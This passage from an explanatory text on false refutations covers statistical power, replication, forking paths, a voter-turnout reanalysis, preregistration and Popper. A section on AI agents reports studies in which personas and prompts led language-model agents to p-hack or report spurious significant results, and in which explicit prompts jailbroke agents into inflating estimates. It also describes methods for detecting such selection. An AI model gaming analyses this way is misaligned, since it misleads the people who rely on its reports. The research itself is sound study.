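Under the departure rule, where a significant result refutes a claim such as "X leaves purity unchanged", low power increases the share of refutations that are false. This is because weak tests refute fewer of the false claims, while the chance of refuting a true claim stays at α per test.

Colquhoun's arithmetic for discoveries also applies to refutations, because discovering a difference refutes the claim that there is none. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 claims of no difference, of which 100 are false. At 80% power, it correctly refutes 80 of the false claims. It also wrongly refutes 5% of the 900 true ones, or 45. So 80 of the 125 refutations, or 64%, are right. At 20% power, it correctly refutes only 20 claims and still wrongly refutes 45, so 31% of its refutations are right.

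*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the general formula for the share of significant results that are correct. Written for refutations under the departure rule, it is

share correct = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

where R is the number of false hypotheses tested for every true one, here 1/9. For the non-detection rule, 1 − α replaces the power and 1 − power replaces α. The table compares the two rules.

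| Share of tested hypotheses that are false | Departure rule, 80% power | Departure rule, 20% power | Non-detection rule, 80% power | Non-detection rule, 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 31% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 94% | 80% | 83% | 54% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 91% |

*Share of refutations that are correct, at α = 5%*

The share of refutations that are false depends heavily on how often the Proposer is right. If most of the Proposer's hypotheses are wrong, even a poor test's refutations are usually correct. A Proposer who is right 90% of the time gives the Test designer few false hypotheses to find, so chance failures make up more of the refutations. The main difficulty in using these figures to judge a particular refutation is that nobody knows in advance what percentage of the Proposer's hypotheses are true.

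Under the departure rule, a Test designer can still earn more by running low-power tests, because each one needs fewer batches. Suppose the false claims are off by half a standard deviation. Each test then needs 128 batches for 80% power but only 22 for 20% power, so the batches needed to test 1,000 hypotheses at 80% power could test about 5,800 at 20%. If a tenth of the hypotheses are false, the number of correct refutations rises from 80 to about 116, and the number of false ones from 45 to about 262. A Test designer paid per refutation would earn about three times as much. The laboratory would also catch more false hypotheses, provided the Proposer could supply enough hypotheses to test, but it could not tell which refutations to believe.

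Weak tests also overstate the effects they detect, because a small experiment reaches significance only when the observed difference happens to be large. In Colquhoun's simulations, where the true difference was 1, the significant results averaged 1.14 at 78% power and about 1.8 at 22% power. A correct refutation from a weak test therefore tends to overstate how wrong the Proposer is.

A p-value just under 0.05 is weak grounds for a refutation even when the test has good power. Colquhoun looked at simulated results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05. In that range, 26% of refutations are wrong if half of the claims of no difference are false, and 76% are wrong if a tenth are false. More power barely changes these percentages.

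### Replications that fail without misconduct

Human researchers unintentionally produce false refutations by running underpowered studies, and replications are the best-documented case. Researchers repeating a published experiment have to choose a sample size without knowing the true effect. They usually take the original study's estimate and aim for about 90% power to detect an effect of that size.

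Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Selective Publication?*, shows with a simple example how basing a replication's power on a significant original estimate can leave the replication underpowered. A drug has a true effect of 2.5, in units where the standard error of each original study is 1. The original estimates scatter around 2.5, and the significant ones average 2.99. Replicators design each replication to have 90% power to detect the significant estimate from the original study. Only 77% of the replications succeed, although the drug works, nobody has manipulated anything and every replication copies the original exactly. If a non-significant replication counts as a refutation, the false-refutation rate is 23% instead of the 10% that the replicators planned for.

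Part of the shortfall comes from the inflated estimates, which lead replicators to use samples that are too small. But replications would fall short even if the original estimates were right on average. Suppose the true effect is 2.5. Replicators who start from an estimate of 2.0 will run a larger study with 98% power, and those who start from 3.0 will run a smaller one with 77% power. The two errors are the same size, but the low estimate raises power by 8 percentage points and the high one lowers it by 13, because power can't go above 100%. Original estimates also occasionally point in the wrong direction by chance, and a replication will almost never reproduce those.

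A later version of the paper, *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?* (Vu 2023), attributes almost all of the shortfall in economics and psychology to this asymmetry and very little to inflated estimates. Selecting significant results inflates the estimates, but it also favours studies of larger true effects, which are easier to replicate. The shortfall is worst when the original studies had low power. If an original study had 33% power, a replication designed to have 90% power will succeed only about half the time.

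Vu then used only data from the original studies to predict how often the replications in three large projects should have succeeded if nothing else had gone wrong.

| Field | Replicators' target | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 92% power for the original estimate | 60% | 61% |
| Experimental social science | 90% power for three-quarters of the original estimate | 54% | 57% |
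| Psychology | 92% power for the original estimate | 55% | 35% |

Power problems alone can account for the results in economics and social science, but the evidence is imprecise. Those projects covered only 18 and 21 studies, and the predictions have standard errors of 12 and 13 percentage points. In psychology, power problems account for about two-thirds of the gap between the target and actual replication rates. Vu suggests that the rest may come from factors such as p-hacking in the original studies and real differences between the original and repeated experiments.

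Vu's model gives every hypothesis a true effect above zero, so each predicted failure is technically a false refutation of "there is an effect". But some of those effects are tiny, and a replication that misses one does little harm.

Some replicators follow an even weaker rule and aim for the same power as the original study. Of the 108 psychology replications in a review that Vu cites, 19 did this. The rule repeats the weakness of the original, even though it looks like the most faithful way to repeat an experiment, and Vu predicts lower success rates from it in all three fields.

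Maxwell, Lau and Howard (2015) argued in *Is Psychology Suffering From a Replication Crisis?* that many reported failures to replicate might just be the result of single studies with samples that were too small. They recommended repeating experiments several times and combining the results, which usually takes more participants than one research group can recruit.

Replication Index considers two non-significant results from studies that each had 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation. Both studies would miss an effect of that size only 4% of the time, so the results are good evidence that the effect is smaller, but they don't show that it is zero. Even together, they don't refute a hypothesis that predicted an effect of only a fifth of a standard deviation.

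Replications often fail even with larger samples. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 published claims, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. Of these, 151 (55%) succeeded. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A study with 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 has only about 44% power to detect one of 0.10, so some of the 123 failures could be false refutations if the Proposer's claim was compatible with an effect that small. A minimum-power rule therefore has to refer to the smallest effect the hypothesis predicts rather than to an earlier estimate.

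*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* argues that nobody can call such a rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. One possible benchmark is the rate Vu predicts from the sample sizes alone. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Thirteen ways of judging the same 2026 replications gave success rates from 29% to 75%.

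## Choosing the analysis that makes the hypothesis fail

A Test designer can also get a false refutation from a large, well-run experiment by choosing how to analyse the results. Suppose the laboratory has tested "X raises yield" with 64 batches per group, enough for 80% power. The Test designer can still choose whether to weigh the product wet or dry, whether to keep the batches from a day when the heater failed, whether to adjust for the technician, and whether to adjust for humidity. A chemist could defend either option in each case. These four choices make 16 possible analyses, and ten such choices would make 1,024.

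Choosing among analyses of the same batches raises the error rate a lot, even though their results are correlated. Suppose the Test designer has ten analyses whose test statistics correlate at 0.8. Under the departure rule, the chance that at least one refutes a true claim is about 17%, compared with 5% for a single analysis. Under the non-detection rule, if each analysis has 80% power, the chance that at least one misses a real effect is about 43%, compared with 20% for a single analysis.

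Running only one analysis doesn't remove the problem if the data influenced the choice. Gunsilius and colleagues give an example in which an agent looks at the data and picks analysis A with probability 1 minus A's p-value, and otherwise picks something else. If there is no effect, A should be significant 5% of the time, but when the agent picks it, it is significant 9.75% of the time. That is the same rate as running two independent tests and reporting the one with the lower p-value. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the "garden of forking paths". The analyses that someone would have run if the data had looked different also count toward the number of tests.

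### The dispute over "being a voter"

In 2011 a team led by the psychologist Christopher Bryan reported that people were more likely to vote in a coming election if they had answered survey questions about "being a voter" rather than the same questions about "voting". The team argued that the noun presents voting as an identity that people want to claim. They had surveyed people the day before and early on the morning of two prominent elections, for US president in 2008 and for governor of New Jersey in 2009. In one of the two experiments, the noun raised turnout by an estimated 10.9 percentage points.

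The political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the experiment twice. Their first replication, published in 2016, had more than 14 times as many participants as the original experiments and found no effect. They suggested that the 2011 result might have been a false positive. But they had run the study before party primaries in August 2014, and nearly half of those races were uncontested. Bryan's team objected that few people care about being a voter in an election that nobody notices. Gerber's team replied that this was unlikely to explain why they found no effect. In 2018, Gerber's team published a second replication, with 3,078 people and more prominent elections (three for governor and one for mayor of Houston), and again reported no effect.

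Bryan and colleagues then reanalysed the public data from the 2018 study and blamed its "no effect" result on two of the replicators' choices. If the wording does work, that result is a false negative, and anyone who treats it as a refutation is applying the non-detection rule.

One was the timing of the replicators' survey, which ran from three days before the election until the polls closed and did not screen out people who had already voted. In Houston, 39% of voters had cast their ballots before the study began. No wording can change whether these people vote, so including them dilutes any effect. If a quarter of the participants have already voted, the average effect shrinks by a quarter, and detecting it takes about 78% more people.

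The other was the statistical model. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on average, so an experiment like this needs very little adjustment. The replicators adjusted for state, date, gender, race and whether the person had voted in each of 15 earlier elections, and let most of these adjustments differ from state to state. That made 120 covariates (background variables in the model), or 95 after the software dropped 25 that duplicated others.

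People who vote in one election tend to vote in the next, so many of the remaining covariates carried almost the same information. In such a model, a few unusual participants can change the estimate a lot. By a standard diagnostic, 232 of the 3,078 participants had too much influence on the estimated effect, compared with none in models that adjusted only for survey firm, gender and race. The replicators had reported several versions of their analysis to show that the result was robust, but every version used the same kind of covariates.

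### Running 1,200 analyses at once

Bryan and colleagues responded with a specification curve rather than a single preferred analysis. They listed every reasonable combination of analysis choices, ran them all and plotted the estimates from smallest to largest, so that readers could see which choices the result depends on. The first list had 270 models, covering choices on which they thought unbiased researchers could disagree. They then added 930 models that reflected the replicators' choices, such as including election day or using the full set of covariates.

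All of these models use the same participants, so chance alone can make many of them significant together, and 5% is the wrong benchmark. Bryan and colleagues used a permutation test to get a better one. 10,000 times, they randomly shuffled which participants were labeled as having received the noun wording, which removes any real effect, and reran every model each time. The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets with results at least as strong as the real ones, measured by either the number of significant models or the median effect.

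| Models | Significant at 5% (one-tailed) | Median effect on turnout | p-value, by number significant | p-value, by median effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list of 270 | 137 (50.7%) | 3.6 points | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| All 1,200 | 507 (42.2%) | 2.9 points | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| The 218 that use only people surveyed one or two days before the election | 216 (99.1%) | 4.2 points | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The two exceptions among the 218 were the models with the replicators' exact set of 95 covariates. In every subset of days, models with that set gave much lower estimates than any others.

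Bryan and colleagues found the one-to-two-day window with a machine-learning method that identifies groups in which a treatment works better or worse. The method gave a 96% probability that the effect was stronger one or two days before the election than three days before. They left election day out of the search because many people surveyed that day could no longer change whether they voted.

### Weaknesses of the reanalysis

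Bryan and colleagues, who were defending their own finding, also made choices, such as using one-tailed tests. These test only for an increase in turnout and halve the p-value when the result goes the predicted way. The simplest comparison, using only people surveyed the day before the election, gave a rise of 5.8 points with a p-value of 0.036. A two-tailed test would give 0.072, which is not significant. Adjusting for survey firm, gender and race gave a rise of 6.7 points with a p-value of 0.017, which stays below 0.05 when doubled.

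They defend the one-tailed tests on the grounds that the original study had predicted an increase and that a textbook Gerber co-wrote recommends such tests for campaigns meant to raise turnout. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on a convention. If two-tailed testing also roughly doubled the permutation p-values, the count of significant models would no longer be significant for either the 270 or the 1,200, and the median effect would be only barely significant.

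The 216 significant models out of 218 are weaker evidence than they look, because all 218 analyse the same people and are far from being separate confirmations. Bryan and colleagues also used the data to find the window in which the effect was strongest, then counted significant models inside it. They had a good reason to exclude election day whatever the results showed, but they excluded the third day because the effect looked weak there. The original experiments also had not surveyed anyone two days before an election, and Bryan and colleagues themselves wrote that data from days those experiments had not used extended the original work rather than replicated it.

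The Replication Index blog's author, who reviewed the paper with ChatGPT's help in 2025, adds that a specification curve still depends on who chooses the analyses to include. The blogger thinks the original researchers would have answered a failed replication better by repeating their own study with high power and a preregistered plan.

The reanalysis gives good reason to stop claiming that the 2018 data show no effect, but much weaker reason to claim that they confirm the original finding. It seems fairest to call the data inconclusive. The reanalysis also doesn't show what the replicators intended. Bryan and colleagues did not accuse them of hunting for a null result, and could check the analysis only because Gerber's team had published the data.

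### Do researchers prefer non-significant results?

One dispute can't show how often this happens. According to the Replication Index blog, there is no empirical evidence that replicators select non-significant results, whereas tests for bias routinely find that original studies select significant ones. The blog suggests comparing the share of significant results with the studies' average power. If studies with 50% power produce significant results only 20% of the time, someone has probably been selecting non-significant results, while a rate of 90% suggests selection of significant ones.

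Replications in economics and social science succeeded about as often as Vu predicted from their power (see the previous section), which leaves little for null hacking to explain. Replications in psychology succeeded less often than predicted. Null hacking could explain part of that shortfall, but so could the other causes that Vu suggests.

The survey of animal behaviour papers by Chuard and colleagues is more direct evidence that researchers sometimes prefer a non-significant result, in this case when they hope to show that their groups matched at the start. About 25 of the 510 tests in the survey should have found a significant mismatch by chance, but only four papers reported any. Counting papers instead of tests would understate this shortage, because many papers tested more than one trait.

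Chuard and colleagues then looked for signs that researchers had adjusted their data until a mismatch disappeared. Researchers who stop adjusting as soon as the p-value rises above 0.05 should often end up just above it, which would produce a cluster between 0.05 and 0.10. Chuard and colleagues found fewer values there than between 0.10 and 0.15. This suggests that researchers mostly omitted unwelcome tests, including those that only came close to significance. Up to 371 other papers seem to have had the measurements for such a test without reporting one. But looking for a cluster would miss adjustments that pushed the p-value well past 0.10, so it can't rule out manipulation.

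### AI agents with a goal or a belief

Researchers can run the same agent many times with different prompts to see what influences its choice of analysis. In Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment, the instructions mostly determined that choice. The prompts, which GPT-5.2 wrote, told the agent looking for an association to weight the survey properly and adjust for income, education, smoking, season and several other factors. They told the agent looking for no correlation to ignore the survey design, adjust for little more than age and sex, and restrict the sample, perhaps to people with higher incomes or a college education. If an agent didn't get the result it was looking for, it could try one more defensible analysis, as long as it reported both. The experiment shows that respectable-sounding instructions can lead to opposite reports, but it doesn't show how far an agent would search on its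 own.

The "no correlation" analysis was also much less precise. Judging by its margin of error, it had only about 36% power to detect an association as strong as the one the other agent reported. The non-detection rule would therefore count a true association of that size as refuted almost two times in three.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a belief instead of a goal. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a dataset, a question and a persona, which was a short description of its views, and was told to analyse the data rigorously. For two of the four questions, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index, the personas were believers and skeptics. For the other two, about immigration and coffee, the personas disagreed about the direction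 of the effect. Each persona was given to 20 agents, and each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, then chose one of the hundred to report.

On both questions, skeptics reported smaller effects than believers. Of these results, this one comes closest to null hacking by agents that weren't told what to find. But these reports can't be counted as false refutations, because a smaller effect is not the same as no effect, and nobody knows the true size of the effect on either question.

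Agents with opposing personas got almost identical results in the first round. The gap grew over later rounds, and again when the agents chose which analysis to report. The logs on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state show one way this happened. Two agents got nearly the same negative estimates from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent accepted them as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the estimates, and planned to adjust for them. Either response is defensible, but an agent that questions only the results it dislikes will keep changing the analysis until it gets a result it likes. A Test designer who treats every significant result this way will probably end up with a non-significant one.

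This is hard to detect by reading the final reports, because most of the analyses were acceptable when judged one at a time. An AI reviewer running GPT-5.4 looked for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). It passed reports from opposing personas at similar rates. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics read 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them.

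### When pressure works and when agents refuse

What AI agents are told to believe about a hypothesis seems to affect their conclusions less than an instruction to search for a particular result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran four language models almost 5,000 times on three questions, such as whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Agents told that the hypothesis was implausible supported it only modestly less often than agents told that it was plausible. Agents encouraged to p-hack in its favour had support rates 34 to 66 percentage points higher than those told it was implausible. None of the five personas had instructions to make the hypothesis fail. The verdict "not supported" also covered inconclusive results, so a low support rate doesn't mean that many agents claimed a refutation.

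Personas may have no effect on newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with Sonnet 4.6 and got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. Thirteen of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and nine of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its persona.

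Some agents also resist direct requests. Asher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, explicit prompts could jailbreak the agents, making them inflate their estimates when they would normally refuse, while neutral prompts and hints about the desired direction had only modest effects.

But an agent that refuses in one task may comply in another. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. In its run on the full data, it declined to lead with the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data, and reruns showed no sign that it favoured significant results. On simulated data with no real effects, the same model reported a significant finding 74% of the time when asked for something compelling and defensible. GPT-6-Luna,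 which had ignored its persona, did so 98% of the time.

These experiments differ in what they pushed agents towards, and most of the pressure was towards finding an effect.

| Study | Pressure towards no effect | Pressure towards an effect | Is the true effect known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fa and Culjak | One agent with the goal of finding no correlation | One agent with the goal of finding an association | No |
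| Miao and colleagues | Skeptic personas on two questions | Believer, pro and anti personas | Only in a shuffled version of the immigration data, where it is zero |
| Bertran and colleagues | A persona told that the hypothesis is implausible | One persona told that it is plausible and two told to seek support | No |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, simulations | None | A request for one compelling finding | Yes, usually zero |

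To measure false refutations under the non-detection rule, a study would need both an effect known to be real and an agent with a reason to report no effect. None of the four studies had both. The simulations by Gunsilius and colleagues measure false refutations only under the departure rule.

### Comparing a result with the analyses nobody reported

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how the result would vary with new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how the result varies with the analysis:

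m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

If 1% of the analyses gave a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.02. To estimate these shares, Miao and colleagues had agents with opposing and neutral personas log every analysis they tried. For the immigration question, this produced 4,392 analyses that passed review, for about $100. The middle 95% of them ranged from a strongly significant negative effect (5.3 standard errors below zero) to a significant positive one (2.9 above).

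They then checked 897 analyses of the same question by 42 human teams. If those analyses were typical, 5% would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant analyses, 40% did. This suggests the teams tended to report analyses from the edges of the range.

The m-value is much worse at detecting a search for a null result. About 71% of the agents' analyses of the immigration data gave a negative estimate, so an estimate of exactly zero would have an m-value of about 0.58 and look ordinary. Null hacking is detectable this way only when most reasonable analyses find an effect. The voter data may be an example, because the two models with the replicators' covariates gave the lowest of the 218 estimates in the one-to-two-day window, and the higher of the two has an m-value of about 0.02.

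Every m-value depends on someone's list, and the replicators' opponents drew up the one behind that figure. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make a strongly negative result look normal without any change in the data. An unusual analysis can also be the best one available, so a low m-value is a reason to examine a refutation more closely rather than proof that it is false.

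### Rerunning the agent to detect selection

The replay method of Gunsilius and colleagues doesn't need a list of reasonable analyses. It checks whether the agent's choice depends on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, with a p-value of p.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's finished code on each. They sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is p or lower, and an unfavourable group, where it is higher.
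3. They give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt, and record how often it picks the original analysis. Call this share a₁ in the favourable group and a₀ in the unfavourable group.
4. They calculate a corrected p-value:

corrected p = (p × a₁) / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

The p-value rises if the agent picks the analysis more often when the result looks significant, but stays the same if the agent picks it equally often in both groups.

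In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had added about three jobs per restaurant (p = 0.025). When rerun on subsamples, it chose the same analysis in 12.6% of favourable ones and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.043. Because the number of reruns is limited, the method also calculates an upper bound on the corrected p-value, here 0.052, and rejects the null hypothesis only if that bound is below 0.05. Under the departure rule, the agent's p-value would have refuted the claim that the minimum wage left employment unchanged, but the corrected test would not have.

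The method needs many reruns, up to 640 per analysis in the simulations. In 19 of 99 simulated cases, the agent never picked its original analysis again, so the method produced no corrected estimate. The method also lowers power. When a simulated job programme really raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the replay test detected it about 50% of the time. Under the non-detection rule, the correction would therefore raise the chance of falsely refuting "the programme raises employment" from 21% to about 50%.

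The same formula can lower a p-value, so it could help check for null hacking. Suppose a Test designer reports a p-value of 0.20 for "X raises yield" and, when rerun, picks the same analysis in 5% of favourable subsamples but 20% of unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is about 0.06, and the difference between the two rates shows that the Test designer preferred the analysis when it failed to support the hypothesis. But the method's error guarantee, like POPPER's, covers wrongly accepting the Proposer's hypothesis but not wrongly refuting it.

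## Setting the refutation threshold in advance

The m-value and the replay method both apply to an analysis that has already been chosen. A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by deciding before the experiment which results would refute the hypothesis. Depositing a dated copy of this plan before collecting the data, usually in a public registry, is called preregistration.

A public, dated plan can still leave the important choices open. For example, "We will test whether X raises yield" doesn't define what result would count as a refutation. A complete refutation rule specifies every item in the table below.

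| What the rule fixes | Entry for compound X | What a Test designer could do if it were left open |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction, and why the hypothesis implies it | 10 grams of X raise yield in ethanol, because X slows a side reaction that wastes product | Test a solvent where the side reaction never happens |
| The smallest predicted effect, δ | 2 percentage points | Name a larger effect after seeing the data |
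| The measure | Dry weight of product | Switch to whichever measure shows the smallest rise |
| The analysis | Difference between the two averages, leaving out only batches from days when the heater failed | Pick one of the 16 defensible analyses |
| The stopping point | 200 batches per group, analysed once | Stop when the observed rise happens to be small |
| The verdicts | The exclusion rule, explained below | Count an inconclusive result as a refutation |

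The reason in the first row matters because a failed prediction only counts against a hypothesis that implied it.

### The exclusion rule

The exclusion rule allows a refutation only if the data rule out effects of δ or more. To check this, the laboratory calculates the upper one-sided 95% bound, roughly the largest true effect that is still compatible with the data:

upper bound = observed effect + 1.645 × SE

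SE is the standard error. The multiplier is 1.645 because an estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true effect only 5% of the time. The lower bound is the observed effect minus 1.645 × SE. The verdict is *refuted* if the upper bound is below δ, *survived* if the upper bound is at least δ and the lower bound is above zero, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

The upper bound is below δ only when the observed effect is more than 1.645 standard errors below δ. If the hypothesis is true, the true effect is δ or larger, so the observed effect must also be at least that far below the true effect. That happens at most 5% of the time. In symbols, if the true effect is θ,

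chance of refutation = Φ((δ − θ)/SE − 1.645)

The chance of refuting a true hypothesis is 5% when θ equals δ, and lower when θ is larger. Sample size affects only SE, so it cannot raise this chance above 5%. The null hypothesis is now the Proposer's claim that the effect is at least δ, so a false refutation is a type I error, and its probability is at most α whatever the power.

Suppose δ is 0.5 standard deviations, which for X is 2 points of yield. With 20 batches per group and an observed effect of 0.3, the SE is 0.32 and the upper bound is 0.82. The data are compatible with effects well above 0.5 and also with zero, so the verdict is inconclusive. Under the non-detection rule, the hypothesis would have counted as refuted. With 200 batches per group and an observed effect of 0.1, the SE is 0.1 and the upper bound is 0.26. That excludes every effect the hypothesis predicted, so the hypothesis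 is refuted.

| Batches per group | Exclusion rule: refuted | Exclusion rule: inconclusive | Exclusion rule: survived | Non-detection rule: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 20 | 5% | 48% | 47% | 53% |
| 50 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| 200 | 5% | 0% | 95% | under 0.1% |

*Verdicts on a true hypothesis whose effect is exactly δ = 0.5 standard deviations (one-sided tests at the 5% level)*

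Under the exclusion rule, a Test designer who shrinks the experiment gets more inconclusive verdicts but no more refutations. In the largest experiment, the exclusion rule refutes the true hypothesis more often than the non-detection rule because the true effect equals the smallest effect the Proposer predicted. If the true effect were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the chance of a false refutation with 200 batches per group would be 0.4%.

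The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) suggests something similar for replications, with an "indeterminate" zone between success and failure, and notes that a low-powered study may be unable to produce any other verdict. It also reports a worry that researchers will deliberately run weak studies if wide uncertainty makes two results look consistent. The exclusion rule has a similar weakness, since a Proposer who wants to protect a false hypothesis can keep running weak tests that never refute it. An inconclusive verdict should therefore not count in a hypothesis's favor.

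### Equivalence tests and small telescopes

The exclusion rule is half of an older method called equivalence testing, which checks whether an effect is small in both directions. The researcher runs one test of whether the effect is below +δ and another of whether it is above −δ, each at the 5% level, and declares equivalence if both succeed. Drug regulators use this method to check that a generic drug reaches the blood in about the same amount as the original. The check on the cancer replications described earlier worked the same way.

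The exclusion rule requires only the test against +δ. If X sharply lowered the yield, that would refute "X raises yield by at least 2 points", even though the two groups would not be equivalent.

Many published hypotheses don't specify a δ. In 2015 the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed setting δ for replications at the effect size that the original study had 33% power to detect. He compared the original study to a small telescope. If an astronomer reports a planet and a much larger telescope shows nothing there, a planet may still exist, but it is probably too faint for the first astronomer to have seen it.

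If the original experiment on X had 20 batches per group, Simonsohn's δ would be about 0.49 standard deviations, and the 200-batch result above (upper bound 0.26) would exclude it. If the original had 80 batches per group, δ would be about 0.24 and the same result would be inconclusive. How X works doesn't depend on how many batches the original team ran, so this method is better for judging the original evidence than for judging the hypothesis.

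### Who sets δ

The Proposer knows best what the hypothesis implies, but has a reason to name a tiny δ, because it makes the claim harder to refute. Suppose X does nothing and the Proposer claims that it raises yield by at least 0.01 standard deviations. An experiment with 200 batches per group would refute this false claim only about 6% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 124,000 batches per group. Claiming "X raises yield", with no δ, is even safer for the Proposer, because only evidence that X *lowers* yield could refute that claim.

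The Test designer has the opposite interest. If X adds 0.5 standard deviations and the Test designer sets δ at 1, the exclusion rule falsely refutes the hypothesis 47% of the time with 20 batches per group and almost always with 200, so more data make the error more likely. The 5% guarantee still holds, but only for the claim that X adds at least 1 standard deviation, which the Proposer never made.

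It seems best for the Proposer to name δ before seeing the test and to justify it, perhaps from the proposed mechanism or from the smallest rise that would make X worthwhile. The Test designer can object beforehand but can't substitute another number. If the Proposer chooses a tiny δ, surviving the test should count for little, because the test could hardly have refuted the hypothesis.

The units of δ also matter. Suppose the Test designer uses the noisy assay from the section on weak designs, which increases the scatter but leaves the 2-point rise unchanged. If δ is 2 points, the chance of a false refutation stays at 5%. But if δ is 0.5 standard deviations, the true effect falls below it, to 0.35 standard deviations, because of the added noise. An experiment with 200 batches per group then falsely refutes the hypothesis 43% of the time.

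### Popper's demand for a reproducible effect

The philosopher Karl Popper, who made refutation central to his account of science, wrote in section 22 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that scientists should treat a theory as falsified only if they discover a reproducible effect that contradicts it, so a single contrary observation is not enough. They must also state a modest hypothesis describing the effect, and that hypothesis must stand up to testing. For X it might be "10 grams of X in ethanol raise yield by less than 2 points", which another laboratory could check. The National Academies quote a related passage, in which Popper says that only repetition can convince us that we are not dealing with a "mere isolated 'coincidence'".

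If a true hypothesis has a 5% chance of failing one test, it has a 1 in 400 chance (0.05 × 0.05) of failing two independent tests. This holds for the departure and exclusion rules. Under the non-detection rule, two tests with 20% power would both fail a true hypothesis 64% of the time, so repeating a weak test helps very little.

The 1 in 400 figure also assumes that the laboratory planned exactly two tests. A Test designer who runs twenty and reports any two failures will get at least two by chance 26% of the time. The tests must also be independent in practice, as the calculation assumes. If both use the same spoiled supply of X, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

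One large test is a more efficient way to get an error rate of 1 in 400 than two smaller ones. If X does nothing and δ is 0.5, two experiments with 50 batches per group would both refute the hypothesis 65% of the time, while one experiment with 100 batches per group and α set at 0.0025 would do so 77% of the time. The better reason to repeat a test is that a second laboratory, with its own supplies and instruments, can catch mistakes that no significance level accounts for.

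### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of two rival theories of consciousness and neutral researchers to agree in advance on what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

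According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and places it mainly towards the back of the brain.

The neutral teams showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded their brain activity with fMRI scans, magnetic sensors (MEG) or, in epilepsy patients, electrodes inside the skull.

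| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it | What the teams found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Prefrontal activity carries what a person is seeing | Failure to decode both the image's category and its orientation from that activity | Category decoded; orientation only weakly, from the magnetic sensors, and possibly because of signals leaking from elsewhere |
| Workspace | The prefrontal cortex responds when an image appears and again when it disappears | No such pair of responses | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern |
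| Workspace | The prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas that recognise faces or objects | No such synchrony | Not supported by the preregistered measure, but supported by an exploratory one |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image | No activity that tracks duration | 25 of 657 electrodes tracked duration, so the theory passed |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised throughout | No sustained synchrony | Only brief synchrony |

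Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing response to an image's disappearance the biggest problem for workspace theory, and the missing sustained synchrony the biggest problem for integrated information theory. The first result is more convincing because the test could have found the predicted pattern if it had been there. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same images appeared, and the analysis detected the predicted double response in 10 electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

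The evidence against sustained synchrony is weaker. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The electrode data were between 1.15 and 4.9 times more likely if there was no synchrony than if there was some, and researchers often want a ratio of at least 3. The magnetic recordings passed that threshold, so the evidence leans against the prediction, but the electrode data alone are nearly inconclusive. As Ferrante and colleagues describe them, the criteria depended on whether a pattern was present or absent and didn't specify the smallest predicted effect, so the exclusion rule can't settle whether the data refute the prediction.

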